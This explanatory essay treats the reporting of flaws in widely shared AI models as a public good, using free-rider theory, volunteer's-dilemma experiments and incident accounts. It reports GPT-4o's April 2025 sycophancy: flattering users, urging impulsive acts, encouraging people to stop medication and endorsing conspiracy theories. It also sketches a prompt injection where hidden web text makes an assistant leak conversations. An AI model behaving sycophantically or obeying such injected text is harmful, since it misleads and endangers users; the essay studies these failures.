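# Free-riding on others' scrutiny when millions share one AI model

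## Why is finding a flaw in a shared AI model a public good?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or other output in answer to a request. Most users reach the model over the internet, on central servers run by a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, rather than running their own copy. Millions of people therefore rely on the same model at the same time, and they share any defect in it as well as any repair the developer makes.

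A user who works out what is wrong with a shared model and tells the developer can protect a great many strangers. But she has to confirm that the failure is real, write down how it happened and find someone to send the description to, and she benefits no more than people who did nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good and expect people to produce too little of it. That may or may not be true of AI systems. If it is, users may be staying silent because each expects someone else to speak up, or because speaking up takes more effort than it is worth to any one of them.

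*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 12 systems for reporting AI problems, defines a flaw broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or similar matters. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet, whereas an incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

### One flaw, four steps

Suppose an assistant can read web pages for its users, and text hidden in a page can make it send part of the user's conversation to a stranger. The flaw exists from the day the developer switches the feature on. Before it goes away, someone has to notice it, someone has to report it, and the developer has to verify the report and fix the system.

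Noticing a flaw takes attention and often follows harm, since the person best placed to notice a leak is the one whose conversation has just leaked. She benefits immediately because she can stop using the feature, but nobody else benefits yet.

Reporting takes time for someone who finds a flaw. The reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's page at the platform Bugcrowd, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed. If the flaw also affects other developers' assistants (a transferable flaw), the finder has to tell each developer herself, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. She gains little from reporting beyond what she already gained by noticing the flaw.

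The developer's staff must verify a reported flaw by reproducing the failure and judging how urgent it is. They also spend time on mistaken and duplicate reports, and users are no safer until the developer fixes the flaw.

Fixing the flaw takes more of the developer's engineering time and sometimes makes the product less useful, since a filter against hidden text may also block harmless pages. The benefits come only after the fix, and they reach everyone, including people who never knew of the flaw. The developer benefits too, because it keeps customers and avoids lawsuits, but what it stands to lose in revenue and liability may differ widely from what its users stand to lose.

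Anthropic went through these steps publicly in 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened the answers of its model Claude. The bugs harmed quality, so they count as flaws only in a broad sense. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first user reports came in early August and were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations, and it closed the incident on 17 September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Users had noticed and reported the problems, but verification lagged by several weeks.

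### Why the fix is a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sorts the usual criteria into three families: a supplier cannot provide the good to one person without making it available to the rest, one person's use does not impinge on another's, and an additional user costs the supplier nothing extra. A fix to a centrally served model meets all of them. Once the developer has replaced the faulty part, every user's next request runs through the repaired system, and users generally cannot decline the fix. Protecting more users takes no additional engineering.

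Fixes to a shared model don't fit the definition of a public good perfectly. A developer can shut out non-subscribers, which makes access to the model closer to what economists call a club good, such as a theatre performance, though a fix is still a public good among subscribers. A fix may also benefit only some of the model's users. When users complained in spring 2026 that Claude's answers had worsened, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products; customers who used the model through the programming interface were unaffected. People who download a model and run it themselves get a fix only if they install it.

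Free-riders leave the burden of contributing to others because they will share the benefit anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation is strongest when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, contributing is probably more of a burden than a benefit to the contributor, and one person's choice has little effect on how much others do. David Hume had observed by 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but that among a thousand, each will try to lay the burden on the rest. Draining Hume's meadow takes many people, whereas one good report can be enough to get a flaw in a shared AI model fixed, so a single user's decision may determine whether everybody benefits.

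### The five-cent flaw

How much checking and reporting would be the right amount? The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer for public goods in 1954. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains it through two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who have to choose the size of their flat. Both of them enjoy every square foot. An extra square foot is therefore worth renting if the amount Cecil would give up for it, added to the amount Dorothy would give up for it, exceeds the rent, and they should add space until the sum has fallen to the rent of one more square foot. For n people, Samuelson's condition is

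MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC

Here MRSᵢ, person i's marginal rate of substitution, is the most that person would pay per unit for a little more of the good, and MC, the marginal cost, is what one more unit costs. The same rule applies to bread. Your bread is worth nothing to anyone else, according to Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, so the sum has only one term and you buy until the last loaf is worth its price to you. For scrutiny of a shared model, the sum has one term for each user, and the right amount of checking is the amount at which one more hour is worth as much to all users together as it costs.

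A single report is a yes-or-no matter. The lecture notes cover such cases with a simpler test, in which vᵢ is what person i would pay and c is the total cost. The group can make all its members better off by going ahead if and only if

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users and a flaw that costs each of them an expected $0.05, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50. Documenting the flaw would take one user $20 worth of time. Fixing it would save all users a combined 1,000,000 × $0.05 = $50,000, so the report is worth 2,500 times what it costs. But the user who would write it has a private stake of only $0.05, the amount she herself gains from the fix, which is 1/400 of her cost.

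Suppose a flaw costs each user five cents and reporting it takes an hour of work worth $20. Reporting isn't worth any one user's time, but it benefits the group well before there are a million users. The combined losses of 400 users equal $20, and each additional user increases what the group loses if nobody reports the flaw. At that hourly rate, reporting would be worth one user's time only if it took nine seconds or less, which is long enough to click a thumbs-down button but too short to describe what went wrong.

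This simplified example leaves out the developer's costs of verifying and fixing the flaw, which belong on the cost side of Samuelson's condition, and the possibility that a report may come to nothing. If only one such report in ten led to a fix, each would be worth, on average, $5,000 to everybody and half a cent to its author. Only the first good report produces the $50,000 gain. A second user who documents the same flaw spends another $20 and usually adds little, and 2,500 reports would use up the entire gain. Samuelson's condition therefore doesn't justify seeking as many reports as possible. Repeat reports do have some value when a failure is hard to tell from ordinary variation, as it was for Anthropic in August 2025, because the number of reports then provides information that no single report can.

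### Two routes to silence

The user with a five-cent stake stays silent whatever she expects other people to do. If somebody else reports the flaw, she gets the fix for free. If nobody else does, she would be paying $20 for five cents' worth of safety. Knowing that she alone had seen the flaw would not change her decision. With a stake this small, the number of users doesn't affect her decision either, because she stands to lose five cents whether there are a thousand of them or a million. More users only increase the total loss if the flaw goes unreported. "Free-riding" may not be the right word for her silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where nobody contributes and the good never appears, there is a free rider problem but no free riding, because there is nothing to ride on.

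Now consider a small firm that answers its customers through the same model and expects to lose $500 from the flaw. If it were the only user, it would spend the $20 without much thought. As one of many it would do better still if another user spent the $20, and so it may wait. Let q be the chance, in the firm's estimate, that somebody else will report, and assume that any report leads to a fix. Reporting leaves the firm $500 − $20 = $480 better off than an unfixed flaw would, and waiting is worth q × $500 on average. Waiting therefore pays when q is above 0.96. For a stake v and a cost c, the general rule is

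wait if q > 1 − c/v

A firm with only $25 at stake would wait at any q above 0.2. The firm waits only because it expects that someone else may report the flaw, and it would report the flaw itself if it learned that nobody else would. When every member of a group is in this position, game theorists call the situation the volunteer's dilemma.

The two reasons for not reporting a flaw can need different remedies. A shorter form or a payment, such as a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports), can persuade a user with only five cents at stake to report. News that no report has come in yet will prompt the firm that was waiting for someone else to report, but it won't change the user's decision.

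Both calculations assume that people count only their own losses, but most people are less selfish than that. In the five-cent example, a user would find the report worth $20 to her even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only about 1/2,500 of her own. With more users, even less concern for others would be enough. But this concern puts her on the waiting route. She now wants the flaw fixed enough to report it herself, so her decision may depend on whether she expects somebody else to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people may also hold back because they don't want to be the "sucker" on whose work others ride.

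### What a shared model makes easier

Sharing a model also helps people find its flaws, because even rare failures occur often when a model receives enough requests. If a failure has probability p on each request, the chance that it occurs at least once in n independent requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of triggering the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. At one billion queries a day, the same failure would happen about a thousand times daily. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a hypothetical example of a rarer failure, which occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. It would probably not appear in a million test prompts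 but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion.

Developers can foresee some failures without their users' help. Jones and colleagues measured how close each test query came to producing a bad output and extrapolated from the highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on real user prompts labeled "toxic", and it underestimated the risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models. According to their analysis, no forecast can account for a rare kind of request if the test set lacks it and the common requests carry little information about it. Users are likely to encounter such failures before developers do.

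A user who meets a failure may not recognise it as a flaw in the model. A person who sends ten requests a day would meet a one-in-a-million failure about once in 274 years. Across a billion daily requests, that failure would occur about a thousand times, to roughly a thousand different people. Each would see one odd answer and might see a normal one if they tried again. Jones and colleagues found many queries that drew out the bad behaviour in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. At exactly one in a hundred, a user would need 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing it again. The developer handles all the requests, so it is much better placed to find the pattern if it looks.

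Hedden and Raghavan (2026) suggest in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring discrimination might be easier to detect and eliminate if all employers ranked applicants with one algorithm, because the outcomes would follow directly from a single ranking. With many algorithms, the outcomes depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire. This suggestion is based on models, not measurements, and a ranking of job applicants is probably easier to audit than millions of private conversations.

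A shared model's advantage in fixing flaws is easier to establish. If the million users were divided equally among 1,000 unrelated models, fixing a flaw that costs each user five cents would be worth $50 to one model's thousand users. A $20 report would still be worthwhile, but the remaining $30 would hardly cover an engineer's first hour of verifying and fixing the flaw. With the shared model, $49,980 would remain and a single repair would reach everyone, though the finder would still gain only five cents.

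## Does a larger crowd of users make a report less likely?

A user has more reason to leave a report to somebody else when a million other people encounter the same flaw than when only one other person does. But a million users have a million chances to report the flaw, so it can get reported even if almost everybody stays silent. Which effect is stronger depends on how many reports the developer needs before it acts and on how much the users differ. In experiments with real money, large groups have mostly done better than the basic theory predicts.

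The theory applies only to users for whom a fix is worth more than the effort of reporting the problem. That includes the small firm with $500 at stake but not the user with five cents at stake.

### Diekmann's game

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person can provide a good for a whole group. Each of n players decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to volunteer at a cost c. If at least one volunteers, every player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A volunteer therefore ends up with b − c. A player who doesn't volunteer gets b if somebody else does and nothing otherwise. For the firm, b is $500 and c is $20.

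Whether a player does better by reporting or staying silent depends on what the others do, as it did for the firm. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. This game has n obvious equilibria, in each of which one player reports and the rest stay silent. Any of these would suit the group well, but strangers who can't talk to each other have no way to agree on who should report. In the only equilibrium where all players follow the same strategy, each decides at random and stays silent with probability s.

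To find s, take one player's point of view. The other n − 1 players all stay silent with probability sⁿ⁻¹, so her own silence is worth b × (1 − sⁿ⁻¹) on average, while reporting is worth b − c for certain. If either were worth more, she would choose it every time instead of leaving it to chance. The two must therefore be equal:

b − c = b × (1 − sⁿ⁻¹)

This simplifies to sⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, which gives each player's probability of silence:

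s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that nobody reports is s multiplied by itself n times:

sⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose the effort of reporting is a tenth of what the fix is worth to each player, so c/b is 0.1. With two players, each stays silent with probability 0.1, and both do so with probability 0.01. With ten players, each stays silent with probability 0.77, and all ten do so with probability 0.077. With a million, each player reports with a probability of 2.3 in a million, but the probability that nobody reports is still just under 0.1. The probability that nobody reports, sⁿ, is always below c/b because it equals c/b multiplied by s, and s is less than one. As the crowd grows, the average number of reports approaches −ln(c/b), which is about 2.3 here.

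In this game, a larger crowd makes it more likely that nobody reports, but most of the increase comes with the first ten players. The ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) matters much more. For firms with $500 at stake, c/b is 0.04, and the risk that nobody reports stays below 4% however many firms there are. For firms with only $25 at stake, that risk approaches 80% as the number of firms grows.

A 4% risk that no one reports can still be expensive. If 1,000 firms each have $500 at stake and a report costs $20, each firm gains $480 on average, the same as if it had written its own report, because waiting and reporting are worth the same to every firm. Together they end up almost $20,000 worse off than if one firm had reported and the others had done nothing. Almost all of this loss comes from the one case in 25 in which no one reports and the firms lose $500,000. Duplicate reports add very little,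 since the firms send only about three reports on average.

Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, studied a version of the dilemma that spares volunteers duplicated work. Several people can offer to help, but only one of them has to act. The probability that nobody acts still increases with the number of players.

### When the developer waits for more reports

Anthropic couldn't easily tell the first complaints of August 2025 from normal variation, and a developer in that position may act only once several users have complained. The calculation below extends Diekmann's game to cases where more than one report is needed, using invented thresholds.

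Suppose the developer acts only after k reports. A user's report then makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 other people report. With fewer, the fix doesn't come even if she reports, and with more, it comes without her. If users are to be indifferent between reporting and silence, the probability of being the deciding reporter must equal c/b. In a very large crowd, where each user reports with a tiny probability and m reports arrive on average, the number of reports follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events. The condition becomes

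e^(−m) × m^(k−1) / (k−1)! = c/b

For k = 1, this gives 2.3 reports at a cost ratio of 0.1, as before. For k = 10, the left side is largest at m = 9, where it is about 0.132. If a report costs more than 13.2% of a user's stake, no value of m satisfies the equation, and the only equilibrium that treats users alike is one where nobody reports. At $20 a report, each user would need a stake of at least $152. For k = 100, the maximum falls to 0.04, and the firm with $500 at stake only just meets the condition.

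Below that limit, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to report, because a single report achieves nothing when the developer needs ten. At a cost ratio of 0.1 and k = 10, the equation has two solutions, with averages of about 7.0 and 11.4 reports. The developer receives the ten reports it needs about 16% of the time in the first and about 70% in the second, compared with 90% when a single report is enough.

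Published work on such thresholds has found the same pattern. In *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023) analysed a game in which the group succeeds as long as no more than a certain number of members shirk, which for a given group size means requiring a minimum number of volunteers. If the burden of volunteering is above a critical level, only universal shirking remains. Below that level, universal shirking is still stable, but so is one of the game's two mixed outcomes, the one with more volunteers. They also recount a 2020 proof by Nöldeke and Peña for groups that need a fixed number of volunteers. It shows that at the best equilibrium that treats all members alike, the share of volunteers, the probability of success and the average payoff all decline as the group grows.

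Real users don't know k, and few would work out the probability that theirs will be the tenth report. The little evidence on how people respond to thresholds is more encouraging than the theory. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes a 1993 study by Murnighan and colleagues in which students were more willing to volunteer when a scenario called for more volunteers. This fits the equilibrium with 11.4 reports better than it fits universal silence, although the scenarios were hypothetical and the students gave up nothing by volunteering.

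A threshold also does less harm when reporting takes little time. If clicking a thumbs-down button takes five cents' worth of a user's time, she needs a stake of only about $1.25 for a threshold of 100 to be workable, though a click doesn't describe the flaw.

### Three ways for efforts to combine

Diekmann's players either act or don't. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian let people choose how much effort to make and distinguished three ways their efforts might protect a system. In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, like the strength of a city wall that many people build. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends only on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

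In the total-effort case, each person has a level of reliability beyond which the benefit to her doesn't justify another hour of work. This level is highest for the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, so she does all the work and everyone else free-rides on her. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated person, so that person sets the level for everyone.

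If members differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very easy, which raises reliability in the total-effort case, and someone who finds it very hard, which lowers reliability in the weakest-link case. If members are identical, the total effort they choose stays constant as the group grows, while the amount that would be best for them keeps rising.

Azouvi and Hicks (2022) apply the distinction to software in *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*. A program's correctness can depend on the weakest link, the developer who introduces bugs. Vulnerability testing depends on the testers' total effort, and the system architect's contribution is a best shot.

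Deliberately looking for flaws in a shared AI model also fits the total-effort case, since every hour of testing adds to the chance of finding something. The shortage of testing can be severe even if nobody is waiting for anyone else to do it. Suppose a flaw takes 100 hours of testing to find on average, so that the probability of finding it within X hours is 1 − e^(−X/100). The first hour raises that probability by about one percentage point. For a firm with $500 at stake, that is worth $5, but the hour costs $20, so the firm wouldn't test even if it were the only user. For 1,000 such firms together, the first hour is worth $5,000, and they would do best with about 552 hours of testing in total. Instead, none of them tests, and the flaw is found only when one of them runs into it by accident.

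Reporting is a best-shot task if the developer needs only one clear description, which may be more useful than ten vague complaints. It becomes a total-effort task if the developer counts complaints. One developer is responsible for fixing a centrally served model, so users can't free-ride on each other at that step. But fixing a transferable flaw is a weakest-link task if an attacker can harm the same people through any of several developers' models, because those people are safe only when the slowest developer has finished its repair.

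Varian found that letting people see what others have already contributed can make matters worse in the total-effort case. A keen person who moves first can do nothing and leave the work to somebody less keen, who will then do less of it than the keen person would have. A public list of reported flaws would prevent duplicate reports, but by the same logic it could give the keenest testers a reason to hold back.

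### Users with unequal costs

Diekmann's basic game gives everybody the same cost and benefit, but among a million users, some will know exactly how to write a report and some will enjoy looking for flaws. In 1994, Jeroen Weesie analysed a version in which players have different ratios of cost to benefit and each knows only her own. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) explain in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* that a player in this version volunteers if her ratio is no higher than the probability that nobody else will. Only players with ratios up to some cutoff t therefore volunteer.

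The cutoff player has to be indifferent, so t must equal the probability that all n − 1 others have ratios above t. If ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that condition is

t = (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹

and the probability that nobody volunteers is (1 − t)ⁿ, or t × (1 − t). With two players the cutoff is 0.5 and nobody volunteers 25% of the time. With ten, this probability falls to about 14%, with 1,000 to 0.5%, and with a million to about 0.001%. Each player is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, as in Diekmann's game, but now total silence becomes less likely too. The reason is that an even spread always puts some people close to zero cost in a large crowd. If even the keenest user had a cost ratio of 0.1, the risk of total silence in a very large crowd would be back at 10%.

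Some people would rather do a good deed themselves than let somebody else do it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) measured how common they are in an experiment. In each of 13 rounds, the experimenters sorted people into groups of two to eight and gave $10 to every member but one. Anyone with $10 could offer to give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, so that the member without money would end up with as much as the donor. Only the first volunteer paid. Participants had 30 seconds to volunteer, and could also choose in advance to do so at the first or last possible instant. They didn't find out whether others had volunteered.

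Someone who only wants the unlucky member to get the money should wait until the last instant, in case another person pays. Volunteering at the first instant makes sense only for a person who wants to be the one who pays. Bergstrom and colleagues call such people "let-me-do-it" types. They made up 22% of participants when helping cost $1 and 15% when it cost $4, or 36% and 19% when the experimenters announced the donors' names at the end. The classification is imperfect, since about half of those who volunteered first in the $4 sessions with named donors said afterwards that they would have preferred someone else to pay.

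Group size had no detectable effect on the share who volunteered at the first instant, but it did seem to affect other people. When helping cost $4, about 40% of participants refused if they were the only possible donor, and about 60% refused if there were at least three. The free-riding that Diekmann described may therefore occur among ordinary participants but do little damage, because a minority acts regardless. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that this minority is large enough to overcome the free-rider problem unless the task needs widespread participation. Their example is the Linux operating system, to which more than 12,000 programmers have contributed without pay.

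Reporting a flaw takes more effort than giving up $4, and the person who reports it never meets the people it helps, so the share of AI users who are eager to do it is probably far below 15%. Suppose the share is one in a thousand, and a thousand people a day run into a certain flaw and recognise it. The chance that none of them is eager to report it is 37% on a given day, but below 1% over five days. If a flaw affects only a few dozen people with an unusual need, probably none of them is eager to report it. An eager user can report only what she or somebody she knows has noticed, so the relevant number is how many people notice the flaw, not how many use the model.

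### Groups in the laboratory

Psychologists had studied the effect of group size before Diekmann described his game. Newspapers had claimed that almost 40 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without calling the police. Later research found no evidence for so many inactive witnesses, but the story led John Darley and Bibb Latané to investigate what became known as the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when more people are present. In their 1968 experiment, an assistant pretended to have a seizure, and participants were less likely to report it when they believed they were in a larger group (up to six people, including the victim).

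Kopányi-Peuker points out that each of those groups contained only one real participant, and the rest were assistants. The experiment therefore showed how an individual's willingness to report changes with group size, but not how often a group of real bystanders would fail to report, which is what matters for a flaw in a shared model.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, paid participants to play Diekmann's game for 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the game's equilibrium predicts. But the share of groups without a volunteer fell as groups got larger, whereas the equilibrium predicts that it would rise.

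Goeree and colleagues explain the discrepancy by adding noise to the theory, because people don't calculate perfectly and sometimes volunteer for reasons the experimenter can't observe. This noise hardly matters in a small group, but the pessimistic prediction for very large crowds depends on a precision that people don't have. In a crowd of a million with a cost ratio of 0.1, each person in equilibrium reports with a probability of 2.3 in a million. If one user in 100,000 reports on a whim, ten reports arrive on average, and the probability that nobody reports falls from 10% to less than 0.01%, even if everyone else stops reporting.

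Kopányi-Peuker tested larger groups. She had 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, connected over the internet, decide once whether to volunteer in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everybody in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. The predictions in the table follow from Diekmann's formulas.

| Group size | Cost | Volunteers, predicted | Volunteers, observed | Groups with no volunteer, predicted | Groups with no volunteer, observed |
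|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 35% | 33% of 33 groups |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 72% | 59% of 32 groups |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 48% | none of 6 |
| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 79% | none of 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 49% | none (1 group) |
| 39 | €8 | 0.6% | 23% | 80% | none (1 group) |
| 103 | €5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | none (1 group) |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% | none (1 group) |

The formula is almost exactly right for groups of three at the lower cost and badly wrong for groups of 100. At the lower cost, the volunteering rate fell between groups of 3 and 15, then stayed at about a fifth. The drop was significant only at the 10% level. A single group at each of the largest sizes would normally be weak evidence, but the individual decisions are conclusive here. If 18% of people volunteer independently, a group of 92 will almost certainly have at least one volunteer. The six groups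 of 15 at the higher cost were somewhat lucky, since at a volunteering rate of 11%, about one such group in six should have no volunteer.

The problem in large groups was too many volunteers. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid €5 each for something that one of them could have provided. The group still earned 90% of the maximum possible, because the cost of the extra volunteers was small compared with the €10 that everybody received.

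Most people who stayed silent in this experiment strongly agreed that they had expected others to volunteer, which is the motive Diekmann's theory assumes. But that motive wasn't strong or common enough to leave a large group without volunteers. Participants also made only one decision, so they couldn't learn that volunteering had been unnecessary. Kopányi-Peuker suggests that with repetition, the rate of volunteering might fall towards the theory's prediction, or a small set of people might end up doing all the volunteering. Her participants with a background in economics volunteered less than the others, so familiarity with this kind of reasoning may matter too.

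Laboratory groups that do produce a volunteer may be slow to do so. In a 2017 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker also describes, groups of three had two minutes to find one member who would make an investment for all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, roughly two-thirds of those only in the last moments. Waiting carried no penalty in that experiment, whereas users of a flawed model would remain exposed to the flaw while they waited for each other.

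### Teams of 300 online workers

Hillenbrand and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory. Through clickworker.de, a website where people do small paid jobs, they hired workers to rate 30 online comments, including whether each contained hate speech. The job paid €0.90 and took 14.5 minutes on average. The researchers didn't mention an experiment in the advertisement. Afterwards, they told the workers that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If at least one member volunteered, everybody on the team would get another €0.90.

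Of the 2,142 workers who completed the study, 1,754 were in teams of 3, 30 or 300. Between 51% and 55% of them volunteered, with no statistically significant difference between team sizes. A second experiment with 2,733 participants gave almost the same result, 52% to 55%. In the first study, 93% of the workers could recall their team's size, so inattention doesn't explain the lack of a difference.

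For the remaining 388 workers, no team bonus depended on the choice. Among those offered €0.90 only if they did the second job, 68% accepted, compared with 27% of those offered nothing. The acceptance rate for workers in teams was between these two, which suggests that some chose to collect the bonus without working. This free-riding was no more common in teams of 300 than in teams of three.

The workers' expectations make the result more puzzling. Hillenbrand and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer, and paid a bonus for accurate answers. The average answer was 61% in teams of three, where the true figure was 76%, and about 70% in the larger teams, where it was practically 100%. Workers in large teams therefore underestimated how dispensable they were, which would have weakened any effect of team size. But workers who thought another volunteer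 more likely were also more likely to volunteer themselves, when the waiting rule predicts they should be less likely to. The fitted rate of volunteering rises from about 20% among workers sure that nobody else would volunteer to about 70% among those sure that somebody would.

Hillenbrand and colleagues call this conditional volunteering and attribute it to norms and image concerns. A worker who believes her teammates are doing their share may not want to look selfish or lazy to the employer or herself. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't assign beliefs at random. People who have already decided to volunteer may assume that others are like them, in which case the decision would cause the belief.

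The purpose of the work may also matter. In a follow-up with 338 participants, the researchers told some of them that nobody would use the additional ratings, so the bonus was the only reason to volunteer. Among them, the share who volunteered fell from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30. Among participants told that the ratings would be used for research, it fell from 73% to 64%, which was not statistically significant. Hillenbrand and colleagues infer that a meaningful task makes people think less strategically. But each of the four groups had only about 85 people, so the difference between the 17-point and 9-point drops could easily be due to chance.

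### How much a chatbot user resembles a hired worker

The online workers resembled people who share an AI model in several ways. They were anonymous strangers who decided alone, the job took several minutes of real effort, and one person's work was enough for everybody. A flaw report also does more than benefit its author, which on Hillenbrand and colleagues' account should make crowd size matter less.

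But the employer told each worker that the team needed a volunteer, described the task and put the choice on the screen. A person who gets a strange answer from a chatbot has to work these things out for herself. The bonus was also certain once somebody volunteered, whereas a report may have no effect.

Image concerns probably carry over least. The employer could see who had declined, but a developer doesn't usually know which users noticed a flaw and kept quiet, so nobody will think badly of them. Users may still care how they see themselves, but conditional volunteers need some reason to believe that others are volunteering too, and users have little idea whether others report flaws.

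The workers who had no bonus to gain may be the most relevant group, because their position was close to that of the user with five cents at stake. Even so, 27% of them agreed to rate another 30 comments. The rate among chatbot users would probably be lower, since these workers had just finished a paid job for the same employer. But even at 5%, a developer that made the same direct request to 100 people who had just encountered a flaw could expect about five reports, and would have less than a 1% chance of receiving none.

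## What happens when users of AI systems meet a failure?

Normally, no one directly asks a chatbot user to report a bad answer. She may miss the failure, think it too minor to report, find nowhere to send a report, or get no reply to one. None of this has to depend on what she expects other users to do.

### Five days in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published a week after the launch.

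Most of OpenAI's checks before the launch had given good results. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

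Users' feedback was part of the cause. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers on several reward signals and adjusting the model to produce answers that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

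Even a user with five cents at stake might click a feedback button. But in this case the clicks probably made the flaw worse, and more clicks of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because a click records whether the user was pleased, and people often like answers that flatter or agree with them.

Other users described the problem in words on social media. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount posts in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, including that the earth is flat. Some users complained that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks. Others deliberately provoked it, for example by getting it to write monologues for unsavoury fictional characters.

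OpenAI spent the two days after the launch monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was convinced something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Anthropic needed several weeks to trace its three bugs later that year.

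Dai and colleagues call the users' posts essential and write that OpenAI noticed because enough people had posted about the same problem. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but neither of its accounts of the incident shows whether the posts or its own data mattered more. The repair was also unusually easy because OpenAI still had the previous version and could restore it without first working out which of its changes had caused the trouble.

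### Why some failures spread

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that contributing is a burden. A user who posts a funny or shocking screenshot may enjoy doing so and hope for attention. If so, posting is no burden to her, or even a net benefit, and she will do it regardless of what she expects others to do. Sycophancy suited such posts because, as Dai and colleagues point out, it seemed to affect users of every kind, and humorous or inflammatory examples were easy to produce. Likes and reposts then served as a rough count of how many people had seen the same behaviour and disapproved of it.

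Many serious flaws affect only a small group of users and don't make for a popular post. Dai and colleagues contrast sycophancy with the "spiritual delusions" that people were describing on Reddit at about the same time, which were severe mental health crises that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Many had been going on for weeks, so the April update can't have been the only cause. National magazines covered the stories, but when Dai and colleagues wrote their paper in June 2025, OpenAI had not published a post explicitly addressing the problem.

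They think the obvious explanation is that restoring an old version wouldn't have solved the problem. They also speculate that long personal stories on Reddit are less convincing as evidence of a pattern than a timeline full of similar complaints. With only two cases, it's hard to tell how much the second explanation adds. But if it's right, word of a failure is also unlikely to spread when only a specialist would recognise it, or when the user would have to reveal something embarrassing to describe it.

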